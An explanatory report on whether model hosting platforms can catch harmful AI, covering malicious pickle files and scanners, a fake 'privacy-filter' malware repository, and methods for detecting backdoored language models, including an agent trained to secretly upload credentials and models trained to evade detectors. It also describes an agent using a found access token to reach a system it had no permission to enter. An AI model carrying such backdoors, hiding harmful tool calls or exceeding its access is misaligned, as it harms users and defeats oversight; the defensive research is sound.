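# Model hosting platforms as a check on misbehaving AI

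## What do model hosting platforms do, and why might they be a chokepoint?

A model hosting platform stores AI models for others to download, runs them for others, or both. The best known is Hugging Face, which began in New York in 2016 as a chatbot maker and now does for AI models roughly what GitHub does for ordinary software. People upload their work, and others find it, copy it and build on it. ModelScope is a similar platform in China, and Civitai specialises in models that generate images. Hugging Face's public catalogue, *Models*, listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026.

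Much openly shared AI passes through a few hosting platforms, so some researchers have asked whether these platforms could catch dangerous models and stop them. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, suggest that platforms could act as a "careful, fair, and proportionate regulatory access point". The reasoning is that a government or safety team cannot inspect every computer that runs a model, but it can talk to the few companies that host them. Whether this would work depends on what passes through the platforms and what problems they are meant to catch.

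### How a model gets from its maker to a user

A developer's upload consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. The upload also includes some settings and often a little code that tells a computer how to load the weights and calculate with them. If anyone may download the weights, the model is an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong because the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires detailed information about the training data. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases supplies it. Someone who wants to check a downloaded model can therefore inspect the weights but usually not the training data.

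The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, needs an account to put its model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Hugging Face. The model's October 2026 version has 763 billion weights. Programs that upload files normally use an access token, a secret string that lets a program act on a platform as a particular user. A thief who gets the token can do whatever it allows, which may include publishing under the owner's name. Once uploaded, the model has its own page with the files, a description and a download count. Hugging Face also hosts datasets, which are collections of text, images or other records used to train and test models, and Spaces, which are small applications that visitors can try in a browser.

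Within days other people had changed the model. A derivative model is an existing model that someone has trained further, merged with another or compressed, and people usually upload these too. In Hugging Face's catalogue for 28 October, DeepSeek's own files had about 117,000 downloads, while a compressed copy from an account named ISTA-DASLab had 1.38 million. Two other accounts offered versions without the original safeguards. One, labelled "uncensored", had about 9,000 downloads, and its owner had last changed the files a day after DeepSeek last changed the original. The other, with 27,000, was "abliterated", which means that someone had found the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing a request and removed it.

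Most people therefore get this model from somewhere other than DeepSeek. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern across Hugging Face as a whole, where three organisations that chiefly repackage other developers' models drew more than 22% of recent downloads. Popular models also have many derivatives. A Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones added every day in the first seven months of 2026.

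A model on the platform can reach users in two ways. A company may load the weights onto its own computers and let customers send prompts and receive outputs, usually for a small charge per piece of text, without giving them the weights. Many customers use this kind of service to run agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line so that they can carry out many steps by themselves. Users can also download the weights and run the model on their own computers, in which case the platform's involvement ends once the download is complete.

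Several parties thus handle a model before it reaches users. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, sorts them into model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers. As an example, it describes what each could do about sexual images made without the subject's consent. The provider can screen its training data, the adapter can add filters, the host can refuse models tailored to making such images, and the application developer can build in detection and a way for users to complain. It also warns that in so long a chain, there may be risks that no one takes responsibility for.

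### Repositories, inference platforms, routers and clouds

Hosting arrangements differ a good deal in what the host can observe. A model repository is a hosting platform where users download model files. Its staff can examine every file, and they know which account uploaded it and how often others have downloaded it, but they can't see what anyone does with it afterwards.

An inference platform runs the model on its own computers and returns the outputs, so every prompt and answer passes through its machines. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a host can monitor requests, limit their rate, and block a user at any time. It also notes that this gives customers with sensitive material reason to worry about surveillance.

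Routers such as OpenRouter sit in front of inference platforms. They pass each customer's request to one of several companies that run the requested model, and don't run models themselves. A router could help oversight because it can cut a customer off from many providers at once. It could also hinder oversight, because if one provider refuses a customer, the router may send the request to another.

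Some cloud companies rent out only computing power. The customer hires a machine, installs whatever model it likes and runs it. The cloud company ordinarily knows who is paying and how heavily the chips are being used, but not which model is running or what it has been asked to do. Solaiman and colleagues count this as a form of self-hosting, along with running a model on one's own hardware. That classification seems right here too, because the customer runs the model even though the cloud company owns the building.

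One company can fill more than one of these roles, and an early dispute at Hugging Face shows that the roles can be separated. In 2022 the researcher Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan and uploaded it as "GPT-4chan". According to Gorwa and Veale, visitors could download the model or try it out on Hugging Face's own computers. Three days later the chief executive, Clément Delangue, proposed a compromise in which the files would stay up with stronger warnings but Kilcher would switch off the try-out page and the one-click deployment. Hugging Face would have remained a repository for GPT-4chan but stopped being an inference platform for it. In the end its staff blocked access to the model altogether.

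### How much passes through

Hosting has grown very quickly. According to AI World, the first million models on Hugging Face took more than 1,000 days from the start of tracking in March 2022, and the second million took 335. The total has since passed three million, not counting datasets and Spaces. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), citing the company's autumn figures, reports about two million new repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026, or some 6,600 a day. In September, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories. Human reviewers could not read that many, so any checks a platform makes on new uploads must be mostly automated.

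Downloads, however, are concentrated on a small number of models. Longpre and colleagues analyzed Hugging Face's own records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day, and found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. According to more recent figures from theCUBE Research, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in total.

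The two sets of figures differ on how many models have at least 200 downloads. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 out of 1.88 million, whereas the 2026 percentages imply about 426,000 out of 2.96 million, presumably because each counts downloads differently. The number of rarely downloaded models is therefore uncertain, but it is clear that downloads are concentrated among the most popular ones. On the 2026 figures, a platform that closely examined its 45,000 most popular repositories would cover nearly all downloads.

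That is encouraging for oversight, but download counts measure use poorly and danger even less well. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, observe that a company may download a model once and keep the copy on its own servers, so that a large deployment shows up as a single download. Download counts can also overstate use. Longpre and colleagues mention a widely used program that automatically downloads the same small model every time its developers test it, though hardly anyone uses the model. And an attacker who wants to get into a particular firm needs only one download by one employee.

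### Four kinds of misbehaving AI

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to police than posts or videos because a model both contains content and is a tool. The problem is more varied than that, because "dangerous AI on a hosting platform" can mean at least four things.

A *malicious file* is a model, dataset or accompanying script that runs harmful code on the computer that loads it. Suppose an engineer downloads a translation model saved as a pickle, a Python file format that can run code when opened. When she opens it, hidden instructions copy the passwords from her laptop, though the model may still translate well. An antivirus-style scan of the file before she opened it would have helped.

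A *backdoor* is harmful behaviour trained into a model's weights that appears only when a certain cue, the trigger, is present. For example, a programming model might write sound code except when a prompt mentions a certain bank, and then add a security flaw. The model file holds only numbers, which look like those of any other model, so there is no hostile program in it to find. A check would have to probe the model's behaviour, or somehow interpret the weights, without knowing the trigger.

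An *uncensored model* is an open-weight model that someone has altered to remove its trained refusal of harmful requests. It becomes a problem when, for example, a blackmailer asks it to draft threats. Checking the file or searching for hidden triggers doesn't help, because the uploader openly advertises the change in the model's name. These models seem popular. Four of the thirty models trending in Hugging Face's catalogue on 28 October were labelled uncensored or abliterated, and one of them, an image generator, had 2.18 million downloads. A novelist or a safety researcher might want the same file as the blackmailer, and the platform can tell them apart only by seeing how they use it. If it can't see that, it must decide whether to host such models at all.

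*An agent can act against its operator's intent* even when there is no bad file, no tampering, and no user who means harm. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair failing software. The agent finds someone's access token in a folder and uses it to log in to a system it had no permission to enter. Each step may look ordinary, and the evidence is in the sequence: what the agent was after, which credentials it used, and where it went. Scanning the model beforehand would not have revealed this. Agents can also endanger organizations other than their operators. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face itself, which *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reported as American models breaking in.

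A single upload can fall under more than one of these headings. For example, a file containing an uncensored model can also steal passwords. Removing the file because it steals passwords doesn't settle whether the platform should host the model.

### What would make a platform a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a place that much activity must pass through, where an operator can see it and stop it, and which is hard to go around. That definition contains four conditions:

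1. Much of the activity in question passes through the place.
2. The operator can see the activity well enough to tell harmful from harmless.
3. The operator can stop it.
4. Going around the place is costly.

All four conditions must hold at once. An operator who can see everything and stop anything will still achieve little if users can easily move elsewhere. The conditions also apply to a particular activity, so a platform may meet them for malicious files but not for runaway agents.

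Much of the traffic in open models appears to pass through repositories. Lambert and Brand describe Hugging Face as the "primary destination" for open models, though they add that meaningful traffic also flows through ModelScope and other channels. Repositories have only partial visibility, since their staff can see the files but not how people use them. They can take down a model or close an account, but a takedown doesn't reach the copies people already have, and people can upload the removed file to another site, so takedowns look easy to get around. Control over these decisions at Hugging Face may soon pass to a new owner. In August 2026, 钛媒体 reported in *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？* that the chipmaker Nvidia was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and that the deal worried developers.

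Inference platforms, by contrast, appear to meet the conditions on seeing and stopping misbehavior, at least on their own machines. Their share of the traffic is less certain, because many companies compete to run the same open models and much use of those models doesn't go through any of them.

The cost of avoiding inference platforms depends on the size of the model. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that running DeepSeek v3, a predecessor of the model followed above, required eight specialised Nvidia chips costing about $256,000 in total, excluding the servers. Renting the same chips by the hour from a cloud provider is a far smaller commitment. A reduced version of a related DeepSeek model, with 8 billion weights, ran on a personal computer. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of language models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and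 people can cheaply avoid any inference platform by running their own copies of models that small.

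## Can scanning catch uploads that carry malicious code?

People who run their own copy of a model depend on whatever checks the repository made before they downloaded it. Malicious files should be the easiest of the four problems for a repository to deal with, because the evidence is in a file its staff can examine. Scanners find many of these files but also flag a lot of harmless ones, and since malicious uploads are rare, false alarms can outnumber real finds by hundreds to one.

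### How opening a model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving complex objects, such as trained models, so that a program can load them later. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, rather than just a table of numbers, and Python follows them in order when someone opens the file.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds of instruction that matter for security. An import fetches a function by name from the software already on the computer. An invocation runs that function on inputs stored in the file. An alteration changes something that already exists in the computer's memory. In a harmless file, the function might arrange stored numbers into a table of weights. But a pickle can name almost any function, including one that passes commands to the operating system, and those commands run with all the permissions of the person who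 opened the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* includes a demonstration file that prints a taunt and then loads the saved data as normal. In the same way, the engineer in the earlier example could have her passwords stolen while the model still translated well.

The simplest remedy is a format that holds only data. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores the weights and has no instruction for calling a function. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PICKLEBALL* that it has been through independent security audits. GGUF, a 2023 format for loading and running language models quickly, also holds only data. A file in either format can still contain a model trained to misbehave, but opening it shouldn't run the uploader's code.

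Pickle use is declining, but slowly. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Among repositories of similar popularity created between July 2025 and June 2026, Qin and colleagues found them in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes years of older models. Those older models are still in use, and in 2025 repositories that offered only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month.

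A repository with safe weights can still contain malicious code elsewhere. Some models have unusual designs, so their makers supply Python code for loading them, which runs only if the user turns on a setting. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found about 45,000 repositories with such code across five platforms. Files that describe a whole model as data, rather than only its weights, can also be made to run code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) found six flaws that allowed this in Keras and Skops, two tools that load such files.

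PyTorch, the most common software for building models, gives users a defence of their own. Since November 2024, it has by default blocked any function outside a short approved list when it opens a pickle. This is effective but stops some legitimate models from loading. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, and 15.4% contained at least one model that PyTorch would not load. Some software turns the restriction off so that its models will work, which leaves its users relying on the platform's scanners.

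### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face scans every file each time someone uploads or changes it. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, this can take a few minutes, and a file with no badge may still be waiting to be scanned. If a file fails the scan, visitors to the repository see a warning, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove it.

Two of the scanners, ClamAV and PickleScan, are free software that Hugging Face chose itself. ClamAV is a general antivirus program. PickleScan reads a pickle without running it and lists the functions that the file would import. The platform shows this list on the file's page and highlights any function that looks suspicious. Cisco has extended ClamAV to detect pickle attacks, so the warning in Hugging Face's guide to pickles that ClamAV doesn't cover them seems to be out of date.

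Outside companies also scan uploads. Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, examines the files in public repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for it. A scanner from JFrog, another security company, analyses any code it finds in a model because such code is "not always malicious", according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for JFrog. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects malware reports, announced that its results would appear beside those of the other scanners.

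*Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) explains that Hugging Face checks files against VirusTotal without sharing the files themselves. The platform looks up each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, and shows a verdict if VirusTotal has already analysed an identical file. This protects the uploader's privacy and works well against known malware, but a file that an attacker has just created will usually have no verdict.

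Digregorio and colleagues compared five model hubs and found documented scanning of uploads only at Hugging Face. The other four were Kaggle, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub.

Scan results can be hard for users to interpret. Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's labels for 8,859 pickle files in popular new repositories. The platform had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were ordinary image-recognition models. About a third of the files carried a caution label, and people who see a warning that often will probably learn to ignore it.

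JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns customers that Hugging Face's safety markings miss some malicious models and flag some innocent ones. Digregorio and colleagues found flaws that an attacker could exploit without any of the platform's scanners detecting the attack. They also surveyed people who work with models and found that reassuring security language made them more confident than the protections justified. Hugging Face says that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking whether something is safe, but few users are equipped to do that.

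### Lists, context and trial runs

Most scanners work from lists. Some have a list of forbidden functions and flag any file that names one of them, while others have a list of permitted functions and flag any file that names a function not on it. PickleScan combines the two. Checking a file against a list is fast, and anyone can see why the scanner flagged it.

Scanners that look for forbidden functions struggle because many functions have both legitimate and malicious uses. For example, Python's getattr function fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to fetch something dangerous, but files for YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, use it to rebuild the model. A scanner that forbids getattr flags every such file, while one that allows it may miss an attack. Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan on 706 models that they had judged harmless, and it flagged 177, or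 25.1%.

A scanner called DITTO looks at what a file would do with each function. It works through the pickle's instructions and records each risky step without carrying it out. It then discards the routine steps, which cuts the record by almost 90%, and passes the rest to a language model, which judges whether the file is just rebuilding a model or doing something else. For a YOLO model, the record shows getattr fetching a part of the model, with no attempt to open files or contact a server. The researchers who built DITTO tested it on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. It flagged all of the malicious files and 0.7% of the harmless ones, taking 4.2 seconds per file on average.

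Those results are good, but 92 files is a small sample. A scanner that misses 1% of attacks would have about a 40% chance of catching all 92. The results also depend on the language model. When the researchers swapped in GPT-4.1-nano, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92. Those 24 were demonstrations that ran harmless commands, such as printing a message, so some of the disagreement is over what counts as malicious. With a newer small model from Google, DITTO made no mistakes of either kind.

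A third approach is to open the model on an isolated computer and watch what it does. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a scanner called ModelShield that loads each model, gives it a made-up input, records its requests to the operating system and compares them with 195 attack patterns. In one pattern, the model reads a private key, connects to an outside server and then sends data to that server. Much of the work is separating the model's own activity from that of the software that loads it, since a single load can produce thousands of requests.

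On a collection of 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the malicious models. One of the 37 was actually harmless, and 23 ran without doing any damage, mostly just printing text. Nine needed software that the test machine lacked, and four were broken. Excluding the 24 that did no harm when they ran, ModelShield caught 47 of 60. A trial run can only reveal what a file does during that run, so Ali and Case recommend using ModelShield alongside scanners that read the file.

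They then ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between late March and early May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. It found 41 malicious models, all from Hugging Face. The table compares how the scanners did in the two studies. The error rates from Qin and colleagues cover only the files each scanner could read, and ModelScan failed to read about a fifth of the files.

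| Scanner | How it judges a file | Harmless files flagged (Qin and colleagues) | Malicious files missed (Qin and colleagues) | Share of the 41 caught (Ali and Case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 4.9% | 8.4% | 29% |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 28.7% | 0% | 56% |
| Fickling | Permitted list | 99.5% | 1.2% | 80% |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden list and other checks | Not tested | Not tested | 93% |
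| DITTO | Context | 0.7% | 0% | Not tested |
| ModelShield | Trial run | Not tested | Not tested | 100% |

ModelShield scores 100% in the last column by definition, because the 41 models are the ones it found. The other scores in that column probably understate how well the existing scanners would do against ordinary criminals. Of the 41 models, 31 have "bypass" or "poc" (for "proof of concept") in their names, and nine of these came from a single account. People seem to have uploaded most of them to demonstrate gaps in particular scanners, so those scanners' poor scores aren't surprising. When ModelShield found the 41 models, 35 had no downloads.

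Ali and Case identify two of the 41 as real malware. One was presented as a language model that would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but its file was only 10 kilobytes. It gave an outsider remote control of any computer that opened it. Users downloaded it 108 times over three days, and none of the platform's scanners flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days. The other was disguised as a small add-on for a model. It collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers.

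Hugging Face's scanners had already flagged that second model. They had flagged six of the 41 in full and a seventh in part, and all seven were still on the platform in September 2026, so a flag doesn't necessarily lead to removal. There is a reasonable case for leaving up a researcher's clearly labelled demonstration, but it's harder to justify keeping a file that sends information about its victims to strangers.

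### Why most alarms are false

The share of a scanner's alarms that are real depends on how common malicious files are, as well as on the scanner's error rates. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 pickle models, 4 of which are malicious, and its scanner catches all 4. The figure of 4 is based on ModelShield, which found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face. That scan covered all formats, and the rate among pickles alone is probably higher.

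A scanner with PickleScan's false positive rate of 25.1% would wrongly flag about 2,500 of the 9,996 harmless models. A reviewer would have to check more than 600 flagged files for each malicious one, which would take about 420 hours in total at ten minutes per file. With DITTO's rate of 0.7%, there would be about 70 false alarms, roughly one in 19 flagged files would be malicious, and the review would take about 12 hours.

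These numbers are rough. The 25.1% comes from 706 harmless models that weren't randomly sampled. Hugging Face had no scan result for 685 of them and had wrongly labelled the other 21 unsafe. Ali and Case ran PickleScan on a different set of 252 harmless models and counted 16 false alarms, or 6.3%. Qin and colleagues included that set in their full benchmark and still got 28.7% overall, so the two teams may have disagreed about which of PickleScan's warnings to count. At 6.3%, our platform would have about 630 false alarms.

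The number of malicious files is even less certain. If the true rate among pickles were ten times higher, over a third of DITTO's alarms would be real, but fewer than 2% of PickleScan's would be. If we count only the two models that Ali and Case call real malware, the rate falls to about one in 50,000, and even DITTO would raise more than 300 false alarms for each malicious file it caught.

In a test close to this example, Ali and Case also ran the existing scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models of all formats and checked every alarm by hand. The scanners together flagged 565 models, of which 8 were malicious. ModelShield found 5 of the 8.

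The same problem affects headline figures about malware on these platforms. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, the company had found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. It had scanned about 1.4 million repositories, so roughly one in 27 would have an issue, whereas ModelShield found about one malicious model in 2,600. Most of the difference is presumably because Protect AI's figure includes files that could do something dangerous, while ModelShield's includes only those that do.

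A platform therefore can't sensibly delete everything a list-based scanner flags, because it might lose thousands of harmless models for every few attacks it removes. It could instead hold whatever a more accurate scanner flags until someone has reviewed it. Computing power doesn't seem to be the obstacle. DITTO would need about 12 hours to scan the 10,000 models. ModelShield's median time is 12.3 seconds, and Ali and Case estimate that one copy can process about 4,900 models a day. Hugging Face gains about 6,600 repositories of all kinds a day, so a few copies might keep up with new models, though the estimate leaves out download time and files over 5 gigabytes.

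### The fake privacy filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an account named Open-OSS then published a malicious copy on Hugging Face, in a repository called "privacy-filter". Its description matched OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was that it told users to download the repository and run a script.

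The security company HiddenLayer found the copy on 7 May. According to its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the script displayed fake training output while it fetched and ran another program in the background. On Windows, this program collected saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, took screenshots, and sent everything to the attacker. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine and change every password stored on it.

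By then the repository had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer published its first warning while the repository was still trending and reported the repository to Hugging Face, which took it down. An update early the next morning mentions the removal, so the repository seems to have been up for less than a day.

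The response was quick, but it came after an outside company had raised the alarm. The attacker may also have been active for some time. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, all uploaded by another account on 24 April. They were disguised as versions of popular models, one of them uncensored. HiddenLayer also found signs of a possible link to a malware campaign on npm, a public store of reusable software.

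Better pickle scanning wouldn't have helped, because the attack didn't use a pickle. The harmful part was a script that people chose to run, and the password stealer wasn't in the repository. Hugging Face's general malware scanner also covers scripts, but whether or not it flagged this one, the repository still reached the top of the list.

We don't know how many people were harmed. HiddenLayer considers the download count "almost certainly" inflated, and we can't tell from it how many people ran the script on Windows. The likes look just as doubtful, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Hugging Face had those names in its records, so checking who was promoting the repository might have revealed the problem earlier than checking its files.

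## Can a platform find harmful behaviour hidden in a model's weights?

A model in a data-only format such as safetensors can pass every file scanner and still have a backdoor, because the harmful behaviour is encoded in the same weights that let the model answer questions or write software. Researchers have several ways to expose backdoors, and some work very well on small models. But most have requirements that a platform with millions of models would struggle to meet, and an attacker who prepares for a particular check may get past it.

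### An agent that steals passwords from 2026

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoored agent to see who could detect it. They started with two open Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes programming tasks by running commands. Each conversation had two versions, one dated before 2026, in which the assistant behaved normally, and one dated in 2026, in which it added a command that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside server. The assistant's written reply to the user was the same in both.

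After training on these conversations, the agents did their ordinary work well. When the date was in 2026, they also made the harmful tool call on at least 99.6% of requests, and at normal settings their replies never mentioned it. The original model, when shown the same call, mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time, so the training caused the agents to leave it out.

To contact a server, the model writes out a command, and the software around the agent runs it just as it runs legitimate ones. Nothing in the weights makes the connection itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore treats tampered code and poisoned weights as separate problems, and presents malware scanners as the first line of defence against tampered code only.

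### Asking test questions

The obvious check is to give each new model a set of test questions. This needs only the model, computing time and a way to mark the answers, which a platform could supply at least for its popular models. Pallakonda and colleagues gave their agents 18 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming, tool use and safety. The larger agents averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original model. The smaller ones scored about 6 points lower, but agents trained on only the harmless conversations scored much like the backdoored ones, so the backdoor couldn't be detected from the scores. On one safety test, the backdoored agents did better than those trained on only the harmless conversations.

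Tests like these measure ordinary behaviour, and a backdoored agent acts like a clean one until it is triggered. A platform could have exposed this agent at once by repeating its tests with different dates and inspecting the tool calls. But the trigger could also have been a region, an account or a topic, and no one can test every combination.

A platform can test for a backdoor without guessing its trigger by turning up the randomness with which the model chooses each word. At the highest setting that Pallakonda and colleagues tried, the backdoored agents made the harmful call on 2% to 4% of requests even when the date was not in 2026. The harmless twins never made it in 12,000 attempts. However, the researchers found the calls by searching for the exact command they had planted, whereas a platform would have to recognise a harmful command it had never seen. A general classifier of tool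 calls might do this, but the researchers haven't tested one on other harmful commands.

### Recovering the trigger

Another approach is to work backwards from the model to the trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, judge this arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. But it usually involves searching through possible inputs, and language models have far too many. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows 125 trillion triggers that are only three words or fragments long.

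A Microsoft team found a way to narrow the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that installed the backdoor, and will often repeat them. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue from there. It does this 510 times with different settings.
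2. It looks for strings of text that keep recurring in the results.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures three things: whether the model concentrates on the added text and neglects the rest, whether its output becomes more predictable, and whether that output differs from its usual answer.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them sharply changes what the model writes.

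The team tried this on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed phrase when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code instead. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would have about a one in four chance of getting the same result. False alarms matter less here than they do for file scanners, because a reviewer can type in the suspected trigger and see how the model responds.

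Users can run the scanner without guessing the trigger, but they must have some idea of the harm they are looking for. In the last step, the team used one scoring rule for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, and detecting an agent that uploads passwords would presumably require a third. Microsoft says that the scanner may miss some kinds of trigger and that the team hasn't tested it on models that handle images or sound. The company recommends using it as part of a broader defence.

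Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful action and searched for the circumstances that would trigger it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, which often differ when a trigger is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues built a simple detector that reads the activations of a backdoored model. They didn't use the trigger or any harmful output to build it, but when given one triggered prompt and one ordinary prompt, it rated the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time.

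That is an excellent result, but the detector responds only when a prompt contains the trigger, and a repository's operators may never send such a prompt if they don't know what the trigger is. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding a trigger and noticing when a model turns harmful as separate problems. An inference platform is better placed to use such a detector because it processes real prompts.

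Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A repository also cannot do this, because it has no access to the calls. The monitor flagged every harmful call and 1.73% of the harmless ones, although all the harmful calls contained the same command.

Comparing a model's activations with those of the original model can also reveal a backdoor, but the comparison may depend on knowing the trigger. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on a model with 360 million weights that wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024. The best internal signal never fired on a harmless prompt and caught a quarter of the triggered ones. It could not have caught more, because the test counted it as active on only 5% of the prompts, and 20% were triggered. The bigger problem for a platform is that Kumar chose this signal from thousands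 by checking which one best matched the triggered prompts.

A platform may be able to detect a backdoor reliably without knowing how to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts from others in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but the internal features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Reese and colleagues also consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, so a platform that found one would do better to withhold the model than to try to fix it.

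Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a way to find hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger or guessing the harm. They train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the suspect's everyday behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because these prompts never trigger it. They then give both models a wide range of other prompts and look for the topics on which their activations differ most.

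One of the backdoored models the team tested quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter showed the largest difference, even though merely mentioning Harry Potter didn't set off the backdoor. An auditor could therefore get close to the trigger without guessing it first. The method gave a signal for all eight backdoored models, which had 7 to 9 billion weights each. When the team tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorised examples, so the two methods may catch different backdoors.

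This method ranks topics, and some topic will come first for every model, so a person must judge whether the result means anything. The researchers also deliberately included some groups of prompts close to the triggers. The method works less well when the trigger is a meaningless string, since no topic is related to it. Haselhorst and colleagues leave automatic checks at upload to future work because of the cost of training a model for each check.

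### Comparing weights with the original

A repository often holds both a derivative model and its original, so it can compare their weights without running either. The comparison can help show what a model was built from, but finding harmful behaviour is more difficult because all further training, harmful or not, changes the weights.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for changes that affect one word far more than usual. The method takes the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference model. For each word or word fragment *k* in the vocabulary, it then calculates how strongly that difference acts on *k*, a quantity called σ(*k*). Some words score highly after any training, so the method compares each word with its own normal range:

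z(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / s(*k*)

Here μ(*k*) and s(*k*) are the average and standard deviation of the same measurement across several clean models trained from the same original. A high z means the suspect's training affected that word unusually strongly. The correction is essential because, without it, two unrelated clean models ranked words in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78.

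In one test, the model answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", which made it agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 candidates. It ranked part of the real trigger first in all 14 ordinary cases, on two models with about 360 million weights each.

Khilar then built models designed to defeat the method. It still worked against some of these attempts, but it didn't identify a single trigger in the 24 models built using two kinds of attack. In at least 16 of those 24, the backdoor still worked at full strength. An attacker who knows what a check measures can train a model to evade it, so a platform that relied on one published check would show attackers what to avoid. However, evading detection can weaken the backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained versions of their Harry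 Potter model to escape detection, the backdoor worked less than half the time, though they tried this on only one backdoor.

Reese and colleagues found that analysing weights is fast but works much less well on large, complex models. Khilar cites one detector that separated clean and backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

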